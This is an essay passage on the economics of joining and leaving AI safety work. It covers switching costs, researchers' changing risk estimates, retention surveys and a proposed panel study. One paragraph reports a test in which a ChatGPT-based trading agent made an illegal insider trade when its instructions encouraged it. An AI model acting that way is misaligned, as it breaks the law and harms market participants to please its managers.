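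A survey of members alone couldn't detect this resistance. If the news were only half as good and members fully absorbed it, the same people would leave and the typical estimate would again be 27%. The two cases would differ among outsiders, whose typical estimate falls from 3.4% to 1.7% after the full news but only to 2.4% after the weaker news.

Resistance to good news has a larger effect if members still accept bad news in full. Suppose the engineer's estimate is 15%, and she hears one alarming and one reassuring piece of news, each of which should move her log-odds by 0.75. She makes the full update for the alarming news but only half the update for the reassuring news, so her estimate rises to 20%. After a second such pair it is 27%, and after a third it is 35%, higher than when she joined. An unbiased person would be back at 15%, because the good and bad news cancel out.

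There is no direct evidence that members behave like this. The experiments make some resistance plausible, but none of them measured how people in AI safety respond to news about AI. The figure of one half is only an assumption.

### Reasons to doubt that members resist good news

Critics of the field sometimes argue that its members depend on a high risk estimate for their jobs and status. Many members could also earn more elsewhere, and one who is tempted by a better-paid job has a motive to decide that the danger is exaggerated, because she could then leave with a clear conscience. Commitment to the field might therefore raise the estimates of people who intend to stay, while the attraction of other work lowers the estimates of people who would like to leave. The second group would reach their exit thresholds sooner, so the field would lose more members after good news than the table suggests.

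Outsiders have commitments too. An engineer who builds AI systems for a living resembles Akerlof and Dickens's workers more closely than a safety researcher does, because believing her work is safe lets her keep doing it without fear or guilt. In the model, alarming news that would enlarge the field by 23% enlarges it by only 5% if outsiders give it only half the weight it deserves. A wide gap between the beliefs of members and outsiders therefore doesn't show which side is resisting the evidence.

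Members may also revise less because they know more. Suppose a newcomer's existing knowledge is worth one research result and an expert's is worth three, and both read a new result that is as informative as each of those. By the rule for combining evidence used earlier, the newcomer should move her best guess halfway towards what the result implies, while the expert should move hers only a quarter of the way, even if she is unbiased. The expert may also have heard about the result months before it was published and already revised her estimate.

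This defence applies to expertise in how AI systems work, which is a good reason to respond less to news about them, but not to years spent collecting arguments for one side. The same career can provide both, so a member may not know which explains her reaction.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same members and outsiders for their estimates before and after both reassuring and alarming news. In the table, a member's estimate moves "in full" if it moves as far as a comparable outsider's.

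| Explanation | After reassuring news | After alarming news | What keeps her in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | Estimate falls in full | Rises in full | What it would cost to leave and return |
| Sunk cost fallacy | Falls in full | Rises in full | What she has already spent |
| Commitment changes belief | Falls in part | Rises in full | An estimate that stays too high |
| Expertise | Falls in part | Rises in part | An estimate that needs strong evidence to move it |

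Estimates alone can't distinguish switching costs from the sunk cost fallacy, because members revise their estimates normally in both cases. Researchers would need to compare members who had different entry costs but would face the same costs of leaving and returning. According to Dixit's equations, doubling the cost of first entry doesn't change when a member leaves. If members with higher entry costs left at lower estimates than the others, that would be evidence of the fallacy.

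A funder could make this comparison fair by awarding retraining grants through a lottery among people who were going to enter the field anyway. The winners and losers would start with similar beliefs. But the winners would also have more savings, which might make leaving easier, so the funder would have to record people's finances as well as their risk estimates.

Researchers could test whether commitment changes belief by following people who narrowly won or narrowly missed a place on a competitive fellowship such as MATS. The two groups should have similar knowledge and risk estimates when they apply. If their estimates diverge after the offers go out but before the programme begins, commitment is probably the cause, because the winners haven't yet learned anything from taking part. If the estimates diverge only during the programme, training and persuasion are both possible causes. How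 participants respond to reassuring and alarming news would then help distinguish the two.

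## What the record shows about who stays and who leaves

Nobody seems to have run such a study yet, so the evidence about who leaves AI safety comes from individual cases, rough counts of the field and surveys of people who trained for it. The two best-known people whose risk estimates have fallen, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and David Dalrymple, both changed jobs within months and still work on AI safety.

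### Two researchers who became less worried

Garriga-Alonso resigned in December 2025, a month after publishing an essay under the name agarriga, *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* He was "fairly convinced" that existing methods would achieve alignment, which here means getting an AI system to follow its developers' intentions. One of his examples was a test in which a trading system built on ChatGPT made an illegal insider trade. The system almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged such conduct, and did it almost 100% of the time when they encouraged it. He concluded that the system had inferred its managers wanted the trade and was trying to please them.

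The essay lists problems that deserve more attention if alignment needs less, including factory farming, the welfare of digital minds and bioterrorism. If Garriga-Alonso had gone to work on factory farming, he would be a clear example of the exit that the theory describes. Instead he became an independent researcher who supervises fellows at MATS. On his mentor page there, he calls the alignment of current models basically solved, but he wants to find out how future models could go wrong before anyone builds them. He is also interested in how groups that distrust each other could check what computations the other side is running. He left an employer and changed research topics, but he is still in the field.

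This is consistent with a band of inaction but doesn't prove that he is inside one. He gives no probability in the essay, so his estimate may still be high enough that he would join the field if he were outside it. His new projects also use skills he already had, so the change was probably easy for him. His case is evidence against the idea that people in the field can't accept good news. He published the essay while he still held his safety job, and in it he warned that people working on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger.

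Dalrymple has been fairly relaxed about AI twice. In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue in which he uses his online name, davidad, he recalls writing 14 years earlier that he was "just not worried about AI risk". He changed his mind after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because he saw that a machine could become dangerously good at strategy without gaining any wisdom. Language models later reassured him, and in another dialogue, Alfour and davidad's *Is there a natural abstraction of good?*, he argues that the most efficient way to make a system good at strategy involves teaching it nearly every human concept, including moral ones. Much of his new confidence came from talking to the models, which he admits would have made him "very suspicious" in 2024.

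He was outside the field during the first relaxed period and inside it during the second, as hysteresis predicts. But he gave no figure for his earlier belief, and he calls the present risk of 5–8% "unacceptable and worthy of more effort to reduce". Someone with that attitude might well join from outside at 8%. The engineer who breaks even at 10% would leave at 8% in nearly all the cases calculated earlier, so his break-even estimate is probably lower than hers.

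His change of job is also hard to interpret. He had been running Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). On 30 April 2026, about three months after he lowered his estimate, ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reported that he had handed the programme over to his colleague Nora Ammann. The end of his term could explain the timing, because ARIA usually appoints programme directors for three years and he had served almost three. But ARIA can extend an appointment by two years, and its *Safeguarded AI* describes the move as his own decision, so his beliefs may have played some part. He stayed on as a technical adviser. The programme has turned towards cybersecurity, but ARIA attributes that to faster progress in AI than it had expected, not to a lower risk.

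### When a lower risk doesn't make the work less useful

The proportional rule used for the thresholds assumes that safety work loses value as the risk falls, but whether it does depends on why the risk has fallen. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has been optimistic for years, and in *Alignment is not solved* he writes that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He told Transformer that this doesn't mean it has been solved, and that people have to keep doing the work.

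Suppose the engineer's work is worth the risk multiplied by the share of it that she can remove. Her estimate of the risk halves from 30% to 15% because new methods work better than she expected. For the same reason, each year of her research now removes twice as large a share of the remaining risk, so her work is worth as much as before. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, seems to see the problem this way. Transformer quotes him as writing that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". A member who shares his view can lower her estimate a lot without getting any closer to leaving, even if her switching costs are zero.

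Colleagues may also give her reasons to stay. *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who had become fairly sure that alignment would happen by default. Whenever he mentioned this, people asked whether he was more than 99% sure and, if not, whether he should keep working for the sake of the other 1%. The essay argues that people should take notice when their top priority has become perhaps 100 times less important.

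The 1% argument can't produce hysteresis if everyone accepts it. If a 1% risk is enough to justify staying, it is also enough to justify joining, apart from the cost of entry. But members hear the argument much more often than outsiders do, so it may lower the exit threshold and leave the entry threshold unchanged. Under the proportional rule, someone who breaks even at 10% but stays at an estimate of 1% loses nine tenths of a year's pay every year. Even a return cost of ten years' pay justified staying only down to an estimate of 7.2%.

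### Resignations by people who are more worried

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the best-publicised of 2026. His post about leaving, which accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", had drawn more than 110 million views when Axios reported on it. A rising estimate of risk moves a person away from her exit threshold, so we can't infer where that threshold lies from a resignation like his. Someone who believes that her company adds to the danger may value her job there at less than nothing but value safety work elsewhere very highly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, appealed to people in that position in October 2026, when he urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies.

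People also change employers for reasons unrelated to AI. Geoffrey Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that the UK's AI Security Institute has been his favourite job so far, but that he is leaving for family reasons. He plans to start an alignment research non-profit.

| Person | Risk estimate | Change of job | Still in AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garriga-Alonso | Fell, no figure given | Resigned, now independent | Yes |
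| Dalrymple | Fell from 40–50% to 5–8% | Director to adviser | Yes |
| Christiano | Grew more alarmed | Joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team | Yes |
| Coxon | High | Resigned from Anthropic | Unclear |
| Irving | No change reported | Left to start a non-profit | Yes |

Counting job changes as departures from the field would misclassify at least four of these five cases. The table also omits the people who matter most for the theory, those who become less worried and leave quietly. Journalists notice when a programme director lowers his risk estimate, but they probably don't notice when a junior researcher becomes less worried and takes a job at a bank. Such exits could be common without appearing in any article.

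### A field that has only grown

AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, according to the estimates given earlier. The number in technical work grew from 300 to 600, and the number in other work, such as policy, grew from 100 to 500. These appear to be the latest figures for the whole field, and they show no sign that the field has ever shrunk.

The 2025 count cannot show staff losses at organisations that are still active, because its estimates for past years assume that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it began. If an organisation had 50 people in 2023 and has 30 now, the count puts it at 30 in both years. The estimated total can fall only when an organisation stops working altogether. By 2025 only three of the 70 technical organisations on the list had done so, and they accounted for 25 of its 629 workers.

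Even accurate headcounts would be of little use for estimating exit thresholds while the field is growing. If 100 people do technical work and that number grows by 21% in a year, it reaches 121. Perhaps 5 people left and 26 joined, or perhaps 20 left and 41 joined, which would make the exit rate four times as high.

Growth can also hide a sudden loss. In the population model, 17% of members left after news lowered every estimate by half a standard deviation. If a field of 100 people lost 17 this way, and hiring then expanded the remaining group by 21% over the following year, an annual count would show no change. The model predicts that recruitment would stop after such news, so a decline should become visible if the model is right. But employers with many more applicants than jobs could probably keep filling vacancies for some time.

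Many members have also had little time to change their minds. Membership grows 21% a year and 5% of members leave annually, so about half joined within the past three years.

The field's average belief does not seem to have fallen much either. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The medians in the 2021 survey of safety researchers were 20% and 30%. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and the newer one was not restricted to risks from AI. Still, neither suggests that most members have revised their estimates as Dalrymple did. If their estimates have stayed high, their exit thresholds have not been tested.

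### How many trained people stay

Surveys of former fellows come closer to measuring exit, but the people who answer them may not be typical. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 78% worked on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. Only 1.4% said they worked on making AI more capable.

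Because only 46% of people replied, the true share still working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90%, if all of them were. The 22% of respondents doing something else had not necessarily left the field, because some may never have got a job in it. One had been applying for safety positions "for years now" and found short-term grants too stressful. Another had a university post on an unrelated subject and thought about alignment in their spare time.

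The next survey, in 2025, looks more encouraging but is harder to interpret. MATS analysed answers from 106 alumni, and its figures for each cohort imply that about 95% worked at an AI safety organisation, but its written summary gives "50–80%+". In many cohorts, most respondents were also counted as working at a leading AI company, so the categories overlap. Almost a third of the answers came from the newest cohort, whose members had had little time to leave. MATS also warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply.

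For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay avoided non-response by looking up the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. He found that about 80% were still working in AI safety, a result he calls directional. He extracted the data with AI tools and then judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, without a formal definition. His sample also included people who were still on a fellowship.

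The yearly exit rate also depends on how long ago people finished. If 80% remain after one year, 20% left in that year, but if 80% remain after three years, only about 7% left each year. None of these sources follows the same group of people from year to year, so none gives a reliable yearly exit rate.

Better figures exist for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has supplied many AI safety researchers. In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2021) checked on 129 people who had said in 2020 that they worked for an organisation in the movement. It found signs of involvement for 70% of them in its own records, such as a donation or attendance at an event, and looked up the other 39 by hand. Most of those 39 had kept their jobs, found similar ones or stayed involved in some other way. Only six seemed to have left, which puts retention at 95.3%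 a year. This is close to Ben Todd's earlier estimate that about 20% of such people would drop out over five years.

These numbers are old and describe staff of a wider movement, so they are mainly useful here as a warning about method. If CEA had counted everyone missing from its records as a departure, it would have estimated an exit rate of 30%, more than six times the rate it found by checking.

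### Leaving for reasons other than risk

Someone can leave AI safety without changing their mind about AI. In a 2026 survey of about 80 people who worked on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, and more than half reported burnout. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* discusses the same survey, in which 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 32% felt lonely or isolated.

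The sample is small, and people with such problems may have been more likely to take part. Considering a break is also a much smaller step than resigning. A comment on the post compares the results with figures for early-career academics, who seem to struggle in similar ways. For example, 29% of the survey's respondents reported hopelessness or depression, while two studies of academics found symptoms of depression in 24% and 26.5%. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but the pressures may come more from demanding careers than from AI.

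Exhaustion can make people leave the field just as a pay cut can, even if they are as worried about AI as ever. Suppose a member breaks even at a risk of 10%, but would leave only if her estimate fell to 8.7%, because returning would cost her five months' pay. Her estimate is steady at 12%, so a year of safety work is worth 1.2 years of outside pay to her. If exhaustion now lowers that value by 0.35 and she expects it to last, a year of the work is worth only 0.85 years of outside pay, the same as if her estimate had dropped to 8.5%, so she leaves. One well-connected participant in a residency for AI safety workers in 2026 burned out quickly, gave up some of their safety work and moved back towards a more conventional career.

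Such departures still affect the field's beliefs. Suppose burnout is equally common at every risk estimate, and everyone who leaves recovers after a year's rest. As after the loss of a funder, only those whose risk estimates are above their entry thresholds will apply to come back. Over time, burnout therefore removes the less worried members and raises the field's average risk estimate.

### Lasting differences or switching costs

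Suppose a good survey found that 82% of one year's members were still in AI safety the next year, while only 18% of similarly skilled outsiders had joined. Switching costs could explain the gap, but so could lasting differences between people. Imagine that there are no switching costs, and that half of the people surveyed love this kind of work and have a 90% chance of doing it in any given year, whatever they did the year before. The other half have a 10% chance. Nine tenths of last year's members come from the first group, so the share who are members again is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1), or 82%.

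Economists use the term *state dependence* when being in a field now itself affects whether a person is in it later. James Heckman, who developed methods for measuring it around 1980, warned that lasting differences between people can be mistaken for state dependence. Longer histories help to tell the two apart. The table shows a person's chance of being a member this year in two extreme cases. In the first, everybody is alike and only last year's status matters. In the second, people differ in the way just described and last year's status has no effect.

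| History | Only last year's status matters | Only lasting differences matter |
|---|---|---|
| Member last year | 82% | 82% |
| Outsider last year | 18% | 18% |
| Outsider last year, member the year before | 18% | 50% |
| Outsider in both years | 18% | 11% |
| Member last year, then lost her job by chance | 18% | 82% |

A pair of annual surveys would show only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. The cases begin to differ with a third year of data. The last row distinguishes them best, because chance has changed a person's status without changing her tastes. This would happen to everyone employed by a funder that closed for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

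Roberts and Tybout faced the same problem with manufacturing plants in Colombia, which they followed through the 1980s. Most plants that exported one year exported again the next. Breaking into foreign markets might have been expensive, or some plants might simply have been better run than others. In a simplified version of their model, plant i exports in year t if

βxᵢₜ + γyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + αᵢ + εᵢₜ > 0

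In this equation, x stands for what the economists could observe about the plant and its market, such as the plant's size. The term y is 1 if the plant exported the year before and 0 if it didn't. Lasting advantages missing from the data go into α, and temporary luck goes into ε. The economists want to estimate γ, which reflects the sunk cost of entering. If γ is zero, having exported the year before makes no difference once the plant's present advantages are taken into account.

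Plants that were already exporting in the first year of the data probably had a high α, so an economist who treated their starting position as random would attribute some of the effect of α to γ. Roberts and Tybout used a method of Heckman's that estimates the starting position separately and lets it depend on α. They also let luck carry over from one year to the next, and let plants that had recently stopped exporting keep some advantage. Past exporting still had a large effect, but after two years out of foreign markets a plant had little advantage over one that had never exported.

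The same equation would work for AI safety, with membership in place of exporting and a person's risk estimate, in log-odds, as part of x. An outsider joins when β times her estimate, plus α, rises above zero. A member stays as long as the same sum plus γ is above zero. Leaving luck aside, the distance between the two thresholds is therefore

γ/β

If β were 2 and γ were 3, the band would be 1.5 wide in log-odds, the same width as the band from 10% to 33% in the population model. The calculation also separates switching costs from any effect of membership on belief, because if working in the field makes people more worried, that effect appears in their estimates and not in γ.

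### A study that could find the gap

To estimate γ and β, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and record what they believed before each decision. Gorry and colleagues could use a government survey that had tracked American workers since 1979, but AI safety has nothing comparable.

The study should include outsiders who nearly joined. MATS alone turns away hundreds a year at the last stage of selection. People who leave the field are even more important to include, and harder to keep in touch with. Judging by CEA's experience, the study should look up everyone who stops replying before counting them as having left.

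Participants would estimate the risk of the same precisely defined catastrophe when they entered the study and every year afterwards. They would also report how useful they thought their own work was, because reasoning like Leike's and Greenblatt's could otherwise be mistaken for a switching cost. For similar reasons, the questionnaire would cover pay, outside offers, burnout and the expected costs of leaving and returning. Anyone who joined or left would answer again at the time of the decision.

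That extra questionnaire matters because annual surveys can show a gap between the thresholds for joining and leaving when none exists. Suppose everyone joins when their estimate rises above 19% and leaves when it falls below 19%, and a typical estimate moves by 0.4 in log-odds a year. By the next survey, the typical estimate would be about 23% among people who had joined since the last one and about 16% among those who had left.

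Careless answers create a similar illusion. Suppose a member and an outsider both report 15%, and a fifth of the variation in answers within each group is noise. Each person's true estimate is probably closer to their own group's average than their answer was. With the population model's averages of 33% for members and 3.4% for outsiders, the best guesses are 18% for the member and 11% for the outsider. The member's greater attachment to the field would then look like an effect of membership when it was partly an effect of her higher estimate. Asking everyone the same question twice, a few weeks apart, would show how much noise to allow for.

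The sample would have to be large. CEA calculated that detecting a fall in annual retention from 95% to 90% takes 185 people, assuming the 95% is already known exactly. Comparing two groups with those retention rates, such as members with high and low return costs, would take about 435 people in each group, which together is most of the field as it stood in 2025. There would also be few departures to study. If 5% leave each year, a panel of 500 members would produce about 113 departures in five years. If only one in five of those followed a fall in the person's risk estimate, there would be 23 relevant cases.

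For this reason the researchers should also study events that affect many people at once, such as a surprising research result or the closure of a large funder. They could learn more from these than from ordinary departures, if they had collected everyone's estimates beforehand.

| What to compare | Result that favours a gap | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates on joining and on leaving | Leavers' are lower by more than timing and noise can explain | The two are about equal |
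| People with the same estimate and similar lasting traits | Last year's members are far more likely to be members now | Past membership makes no difference |
| Members who lose their jobs when a funder closes | Those with middling estimates seldom return | They return as readily as the most worried |
| Members with high and low costs of returning | Those with high costs leave at lower estimates | They leave at the same estimates |
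| Members who say they would not join today | There are many, and they stay for years | There are few, or they soon leave |

Some results would need careful interpretation. If displaced members return regardless of their risk estimates, returning may just be easy, which would imply a narrow band. If nearly everyone who left did so because of burnout or family, the gap could be real but have little effect on the field's size.

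The comparison in the last row needs no new organisation and could begin with the next alumni survey. MATS would have to ask the same people two new questions each year, how high they think the risk is and whether they would enter the field today if they were outside it. In the population model with a wide band, 55% of members would answer no to the second question, or somewhat fewer if the field were growing fast. If almost everyone answered yes, it would be hard to believe that the band was nearly that wide.
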